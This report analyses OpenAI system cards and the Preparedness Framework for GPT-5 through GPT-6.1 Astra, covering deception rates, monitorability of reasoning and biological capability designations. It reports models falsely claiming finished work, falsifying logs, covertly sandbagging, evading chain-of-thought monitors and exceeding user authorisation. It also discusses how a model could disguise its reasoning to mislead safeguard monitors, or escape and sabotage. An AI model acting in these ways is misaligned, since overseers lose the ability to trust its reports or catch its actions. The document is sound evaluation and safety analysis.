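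OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. gpt-5-thinking was poor at this, as o3 had been. A model that can't follow such simple instructions would probably struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. METR found supporting evidence in other models doing complex tasks. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for a monitor to notice.

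These measurements can change a lot with the method. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of GPT-5.4 Thinking had improved substantially in tests of agentic misalignment, where a model might scheme or sabotage its work, and had worsened on impossible tasks. OpenAI's revision of 24 April reversed both results. OpenAI attributed much of the new decline in the misalignment tests to a mismatch between the monitor and the program that graded the answers, and cautioned that there were few real cases to detect. It planned to drop two of the evaluations until it had fixed them. The comparison between gpt-5-thinking and o3 comes from the same suite and was published on the same day, so it deserves similar caution.

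### How later models scored

In December 2025, OpenAI ran three of its deception tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and monitored both models' real traffic. The table shows those results alongside the ones from August.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing images, strict format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
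| Missing images, lenient format | 87% (format not given) | 9% (format not given) | 34.1% | 54% |
| Production conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

As with hallucination rates, small differences between August and December may only reflect changes in how OpenAI ran the tests. The rise on missing images is harder to explain this way because it is so large. GPT-5.2 answered questions about absent charts in more than half of cases, and in nearly nine out of ten when the prompt demanded a strict format such as a single integer.

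OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the requested format over declining to answer. A prompt that asks for only an integer leaves a model little room to mention that the chart is missing, so the test is partly responsible for the failure. But GPT-5.1 did much better on the same strict prompts, so the test can't fully explain it. GPT-5 behaved similarly in Log Falsification, where it also followed a strongly worded instruction instead of being honest.

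In the coding evaluation, when a task did not match the codebase, GPT-5.2 tended to build the missing program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably harmless because the model made a real attempt and did not falsely claim success.

GPT-5's improvement over o3 in production traffic was lost in GPT-5.1, whose deception rate of 7.7% was higher than o3's. The rate fell to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI describes as slightly lower than GPT-5's. On prompts resembling traffic that had previously led to deception, the rate fell from 11.8% for GPT-5.1 to 5.4% for GPT-5.2.

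The low production rate for GPT-5.2 may be an undercount, because a monitor that depends on the model's reasoning would miss some deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5, and substantially less so in tests of sandbagging. Staff inspected the cases the monitor had missed and found what seemed to be real sandbagging that nobody could have detected from the reasoning. In one example, the model wrote that it should not use a hint but still became more likely to choose a wrong answer.

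OpenAI changed its method again for GPT-5.4. It took conversations representative of recent traffic, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and classified the results automatically. The method estimates a model's behaviour before release, and OpenAI used it mainly to check for large increases in deception. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports higher rates than GPT-5.4 in some categories and lower rates in others. It also warns of bias in the method, because GPT-5.4's rewritten answers produced different rates from its original ones.

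OpenAI applied the same idea to its own staff's use of coding agents, with a simulator in place of the real tools. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, sometimes treating existing work as its own or ignoring limits on what it could change. Nearly all of this was minor, and 0.01% of cases for both models were at the second-highest severity level. The monitor was very good at recognising serious misconduct it had been told to look for. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, it rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, but it still rated 95% of them at the next level down or higher.

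By September 2026, monitoring had become a more pressing concern. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where it was told to do so. However, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), stressing that the model may not be reliable in other settings just because no failures were observed.

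In discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. In August 2025, it was reasonable to read a lower deception rate as an improvement, since gpt-5-thinking's reasoning seems to have been at least as easy to monitor as o3's. The same fall would be much weaker evidence of honesty in a model that can evade its monitors.

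## Whether the two kinds of evidence were joined

OpenAI announced GPT-5's High designation and its lower rates of hallucination and deception in the same document. It could have weighed the two together, because a model's behaviour can affect both what a capability test measures and how well safeguards work. A deceptive model might hide its abilities from a tester, and a more accurate one might be more useful to a novice.

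### How OpenAI arranged the GPT-5 card

In the introduction to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI mentions fewer hallucinations in one paragraph and the High designation in the next, without connecting them. The details are in separate chapters. The table below lists headings instead of section numbers because OpenAI inserted its April 2026 chapter before the Preparedness Framework chapter, so older section numbers may no longer match.

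| Heading | What OpenAI reports there | Reference to the other kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions | The new safety training | Gives biology as an example of a dual-use field |
| Hallucinations | Factual error rates | None |
| Deception | Tests on impossible tasks, monitoring of conversations | None |
| Red Teaming & External Assessments | Tests on planning violent attacks and on hidden malicious instructions | Sends readers to the biological safeguards for the bioweapons tests |
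| Chain of Thought Evaluations | How well monitors can read the model's reasoning | None |
| Biological and Chemical | Biology tests, the designation and the reasons for it | None |
| External Evaluations by METR | Autonomy, the search for sandbagging | None |
| Research Category Update: Sandbagging | Apollo Research's deception tests | Quotes the monitoring results from "Deception" |
| Safeguards for High Biological and Chemical Risk | Safeguards, red-teaming and remaining risks | Refers back to safe-completions and to the design of the attack-planning tests |

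The last four headings belong to the Preparedness chapter, where OpenAI refers back to its behavioural work twice. In the sandbagging section, it compares Apollo Research's deception rates with those from its own monitoring of ordinary conversations, to explain that Apollo's tests were meant to provoke deception. Both sets of figures are behavioural, so the comparison doesn't connect behaviour with capability. The second reference, to safe-completions in the safeguards section, does affect the biological case.

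OpenAI gives its reasons for the designation under "Biological and Chemical" and does not mention hallucination, deception or sandbagging there. METR's search for sandbagging appears under AI self-improvement and did not cover the biology tests.

### What the framework asks for

OpenAI's policy gives it reasons to connect behaviour with capability. The Preparedness Framework names five research categories, abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. Some need better measurement first, while others matter mainly because they could undermine the safeguards OpenAI relies on elsewhere. The three in the table are the most relevant to GPT-5.

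| Research category | What it covers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in evaluations than under real conditions | Use testing methods that overcome it, or a conservative upper bound on the results |
| Undermining safeguards | Acting against safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with monitoring models or planting flaws in safeguard code | If the model is High or Critical in any tracked category, make the safeguards case robust to whatever testers discovered |
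| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, without human direction, that is enough to cause a High-level harm | If the model is High or Critical in any tracked category, require a "misalignment" safeguards report |

The other two categories are a model's ability to replicate itself and survive independently, which OpenAI would move to its tracked list, and nuclear and radiological help, on which it would consult the US government. OpenAI also promises to share, where feasible, summaries of its findings in all five areas.

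It is unclear how binding the responses are. OpenAI labels the column "Potential response", but two of the three entries above use the word "require". Those two entries apply only if a model "has" High capability, and OpenAI only treated gpt-5-thinking as though it did. If the designation was voluntary, OpenAI could argue that neither entry applied. That would be odd, because the precaution was meant to provide safeguards that would work if the model turned out to have High capability.

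A misalignment report would address a different risk from the biological safeguards case. OpenAI considers safeguards against malicious users who cause harm with a model's help separately from safeguards against misaligned models that cause harm themselves.

Appendix C.2 of the policy lists five claims OpenAI could make about a misaligned model, and at least one must cover each plausible route to harm. Some of the GPT-5 evidence bears on them:

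| Claim | Relevant evidence on gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|
| The model can't carry out the harm autonomously | METR found that it completed half of tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| It reliably applies human values, with minimal signs of deception or scheming | Deception fell by about half compared with o3, but rose sharply under a strongly worded goal |
| It reliably follows instructions | The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of answers, and OpenAI counts lying to appease a user as evidence against this claim |
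| Humans and AI monitors will detect harmful actions | Its reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's |
| The system's design prevents harmful actions | Not a question the behavioural tests address |

The first claim would have been the easiest to defend. METR's estimate from software tasks had a 95% interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, while OpenAI expected someone making a biological weapon to need weeks or months of help. METR also thought it unlikely that gpt-5-thinking could replicate and survive on its own.

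This evidence suggests that gpt-5-thinking lacked long-range autonomy. If so, the policy probably did not call for a misalignment report, though OpenAI doesn't say this in the card. The response on undermining safeguards is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI names deception as an example and had found some deception.

### Deception and the capability tests

OpenAI and SecureBio used helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking in their biology tests. Apollo Research found that a helpful-only version acted deceptively in 28% of runs, compared with about 4% for the ordinary model. OpenAI reports these two facts under separate headings and does not discuss what one might mean for the other.

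OpenAI also doesn't say whether SecureBio and Apollo tested the same model. SecureBio's helpful-only checkpoint was dated 26 July, but OpenAI gives no date for Apollo's checkpoint. The 28% rate may therefore not apply to the version that answered the biology questions.

Even if the rate does apply, it is weak evidence that the biology scores were too low. Apollo had given the model reasons to deceive, but a biology quiz usually gives a model no reason to fail. The helpful-only version's tendency to put a goal ahead of honesty would probably make it try harder on a quiz.

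The helpful-only version's low score on SecureBio's Human Pathogen test is harder to dismiss, because the model could have underperformed deliberately. But damage from the extra training explains the score at least as well.

OpenAI could have checked by running a monitor over the model's reasoning on the biology questions, as METR did for its own tasks, but it does not report doing so. Finding nothing would have been some reassurance, though a monitor can miss cases. METR recommended stronger methods, including additional training to bring out hidden ability, as models approach dangerous levels of capability.

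The policy's other option, a conservative upper bound, needs no proof that the model was sandbagging. In an invented example, a model scores 40% on a test where the median specialist scores 42%. A monitor finds signs of deliberate failure in 5% of all the answers, and all of those answers are wrong. Counting them as correct gives

40% + 5% = 45%.

If the monitor catches only half of the deliberate failures, the bound becomes

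40% + 5% / 0.5 = 50%.

The original score puts the model below the specialist, while both bounds put it above.

OpenAI later let a model's refusals and safe completions change how it interpreted a capability score, which it did not do in August 2025. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports two scores for the tacit-knowledge test, one of which counts every refusal and safe completion as correct. GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking all exceed the expert consensus of 80% on that score but fall below it on the other.

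The precautionary designation limited the damage a hidden ability could do, because OpenAI would already have had the High safeguards running if gpt-5-thinking had crossed the High threshold undetected. Sandbagging would have been more serious if it had hidden Critical capability, for which OpenAI had no adequate safeguards. OpenAI asked Signature Science to test ChatGPT agent for Critical capability, but it lists no such test among its biology tests for gpt-5-thinking.

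### Deception and the biological safeguards

OpenAI's published case for the biological safeguards is entirely about people who might misuse or steal the model. OpenAI does not consider whether the model itself might act against the safeguards.

A deceptive model could weaken the safeguards by making its answers or reasoning look harmless. FAR.AI, which tested ChatGPT agent, saw an advantage in monitoring the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, because a monitor could then consider the model's intent. This advantage depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing. A model that disguised its reasoning could produce a dangerous answer and mislead the monitor meant to block it.

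An attacker might also try to make a model deceptive. Appendix C.2 of OpenAI's policy covers harm by a model "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary", so the policy does not treat misuse and misalignment as completely separate. A strongly worded goal in its instructions made GPT-5 much more deceptive in Apollo Research's Log Falsification test. Developers who use the API can write standing instructions, which an attacker could use to give the model a goal.

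But Apollo's test did not involve biological monitors. Red teamers had tried to defeat those monitors through the API, and they were free to use instructions of this kind. The monitor would have blocked all three practically useful answers that OpenAI's biology experts obtained. UK AISI found one attack that got past every layer, but OpenAI does not say how it worked.

The deception OpenAI found in ordinary use was mostly about the model's own work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, so it also gives little reason to expect the model to help an attacker. The model also had poor control over its written reasoning, which made it less likely to hide a plan there, though OpenAI did not connect that result with the biological safeguards.

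OpenAI could therefore have made a reasonable argument that gpt-5-thinking's deception did not threaten its biological safeguards. It had evidence for most of the argument by August 2025. The policy calls for this kind of argument in response to a model that undermines safeguards, but the public summary of the safeguards case does not include one.

### Fewer errors and help for novices

A more accurate model can be much more useful for work with many steps. Take a harmless task with 20 steps, such as following a complicated recipe, and suppose that one wrong instruction ruins the result. If the model gets each step wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance of success is

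(1 − *e*)²⁰.

If a model has a 10% error rate at each step of a 20-step task, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. Cutting errors by 65%, the relative reduction OpenAI reported for factual claims in everyday conversations, lowers the error rate to 3.5% per step and raises the success rate to 49%. The model becomes four times as likely to complete the task without learning to do anything new.

The size of the effect depends on which measurement applies. The table also includes the 13% fall in gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate on SimpleQA and a case in which the user notices and corrects half of the model's mistakes.

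| Errors per step | Success if the user notices no mistakes | Success if the user notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 36% |
| 8.7% (a 13% reduction) | 16% | 41% |
| 3.5% (a 65% reduction) | 49% | 70% |

People who can't spot a model's mistakes gain the most from a more accurate model, and novices often can't. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent and the 2026 laboratory trial both suggest that unreliable advice was one of the things protecting the public. If so, making the advice more reliable would remove some of that protection.

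Training a model to be honest about its failures could also make it more useful to someone with bad intentions. A novice who believed ChatGPT agent's false biodesign results would have wasted time on useless sequences. If the model had admitted the failure, the novice would have known to look for help elsewhere.

The main evidence against this concern is that gpt-5-thinking's biology scores barely differed from o3's. Even SecureBio's longer tasks, where small improvements in reliability should add up, showed no consistent gain. If gpt-5-thinking had made 65% fewer mistakes in laboratory work, some of these tests should have shown a clear difference.

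They could still have missed a change in how the model handled questions it couldn't answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking improved mostly by declining to answer. A biology test that counts only right answers would not show that kind of improvement, but a novice might benefit from knowing when the model was unsure.

OpenAI could have tested this by reporting wrong answers and refusals separately on its biology questions, or by repeating its novice study with gpt-5-thinking, but it reported neither. The available scores suggest that any extra help for novices was small, and they do not support treating the fall in hallucination as evidence that the model had reached High.

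### Safe-completions in the biological case

Safe-completion training is the only behavioural improvement OpenAI uses in its biological argument. In the safeguards section, OpenAI cites it as a reason the model is less likely to give actionable help. Its biology red teamers also judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 60% of the time.

A larger experiment on violent attacks supports this result. OpenAI asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to question both models without knowing which was which. They rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time (95% interval 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI attributes the difference to how much detail the models gave and to safe-completion training. The two causes are hard to separate because the training teaches the model to leave out dangerous detail.

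This is a sound use of behavioural evidence, because OpenAI needs to know how the released model responds to requests for dangerous help in order to judge the safeguards, and these tests measure that. The results contributed to the judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release. They did not affect the separate High designation, which depends on what the model could do without its safety training.

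### The case for separate reporting

There are good reasons not to let behaviour influence a capability rating. An honest model and a dishonest one with the same knowledge would be about equally dangerous if someone stole and retrained them. Retraining can also remove good behaviour, as Apollo Research's results for the helpful-only version suggest.

OpenAI had tried mixing capability and safety training before. In the change log for version 2 of its policy, OpenAI describes rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place as "flawed". Refusals in such a test can hide the model's capabilities. Under version 2, OpenAI measures capability first and then tests each safeguard separately.

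Misuse and misalignment also need different defences. A filter that blocks instructions for growing a virus would not stop an agent from falsifying a safety record. If OpenAI combined both risks in one score, the score could improve even as one of the risks got worse.

METR raised a further problem with relying on a system card. It received access to gpt-5-thinking only shortly before release, but a model that can sabotage research or replicate itself is already dangerous while its developer is using it internally. If METR had found either ability, the best time to act would already have passed. OpenAI therefore needs to deal with misalignment earlier in development, whatever it writes in the card.

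The company may also have connected the evidence in private. Staff must include in the Capabilities Report any observation that affects how SAG should interpret the test results, which could cover signs of sandbagging. The internal Safeguards Report is longer than the published summary, which omits details that would help attackers. Outsiders can't tell what either report contained.

Secrecy is a weaker defence for some of these omissions than for others. OpenAI could have disclosed any check of the biology tests for sandbagging, and the result, without helping an attacker. It had also committed to publishing its reasons for a major release and any other decisive context. If hallucination or deception had been decisive in August 2025, OpenAI should have said so, at least in summary. It didn't, which is some evidence that neither was decisive.

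These arguments justify separate thresholds for capability and behaviour. They are less convincing as a reason not to discuss how one might affect the other, especially when the policy calls for that discussion.

### The ChatGPT agent card

In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI reports no tests for scheming, deception or sandbagging. This is surprising because the product can act on a user's behalf and belongs to the same family as o3, which OpenAI knew could make false claims about its actions.

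OpenAI did test other behaviour that could harm users. The agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that required it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. For financial transactions, sensitive messages and changes to file permissions, the rate was at least 99.9%. OpenAI also tested how well the agent resisted malicious instructions on web pages. It treated all these tests as product safety, separate from the biological designation.

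OpenAI also had evidence about the agent's reliability in biology. SecureBio noticed false program output, and the invited experts warned about serious mistakes. OpenAI mentions neither in its reasons for the designation.

The hallucination results would have complicated those reasons. ChatGPT agent hallucinated more often than o3, while gpt-5-thinking hallucinated less often, and OpenAI treated both models as High. For the agent, OpenAI cited a small improvement in capability without asking whether less accurate answers might offset that improvement. This suggests that hallucination had little or no influence on either designation, which is consistent with the policy's focus on capability.

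### Misalignment in the GPT-5.4 card

In March 2026, OpenAI connected capability and behaviour more openly, but about cybersecurity rather than biology. GPT-5.4 Thinking was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Under the heading "Misalignment risks and internal deployment", OpenAI explains that a model good at hacking could get past the controls that would otherwise stop it from copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research.

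OpenAI said such a model would also need a tendency to do these things and enough autonomy to pursue them over a long period. The company had no evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking had either. It based this assessment partly on TerminalBench, which tests work in a computer's command line, and partly on its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, which had trouble staying coherent and keeping to a goal.

This reasoning considers how a capability and a behavioural tendency could combine to cause harm, which OpenAI did not do in the GPT-5 card. But OpenAI does not cite its best evidence on the model's tendencies, which appears a few pages earlier. Apollo Research found no case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking covertly acted against its developers, for example by disabling oversight. The overall deception rate was about 1% when the testers did not nudge the model towards deception.

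Apollo's other results were less reassuring. When the model had an explicit goal that a low score would serve, it sandbagged, and its accuracy fell by six percentage points. Without such a goal it did not sandbag, but it often seemed to recognise the test and decide not to manipulate the result. It showed awareness of being evaluated in 21.3% of samples, a higher rate than earlier models. Apollo had not tested whether the model could hide sabotage under realistic monitoring.

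OpenAI did not extend this reasoning to biology, where it still treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards. The difference follows from the framework's table of tracked categories, where OpenAI asks for safeguards against misalignment for High capability in cybersecurity but not in biology. The new passage is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind about GPT-5.

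### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Six months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the model's behaviour. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

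The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up on hard tasks. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it work through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse at staying within its limits.

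OpenAI weighed the model's greater capability against its worse behaviour and was willing to hold it back because it was less honest about its work. These accounts concern the release as a whole, not a biological designation, and they do not say whether the Preparedness Framework determined the outcome.

GPT-5 could not have shown this, because its behaviour had mostly improved and OpenAI had no conflict to resolve. GPT-5.1, released in 2025, is a closer comparison. The monitor flagged deception in its production conversations more often than in o3's, though OpenAI may not have known this before the release, and the two rates may not be fully comparable. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had also broken into outside systems, so a model that exceeded its authority and misreported its actions was more dangerous than it would have been a year earlier.
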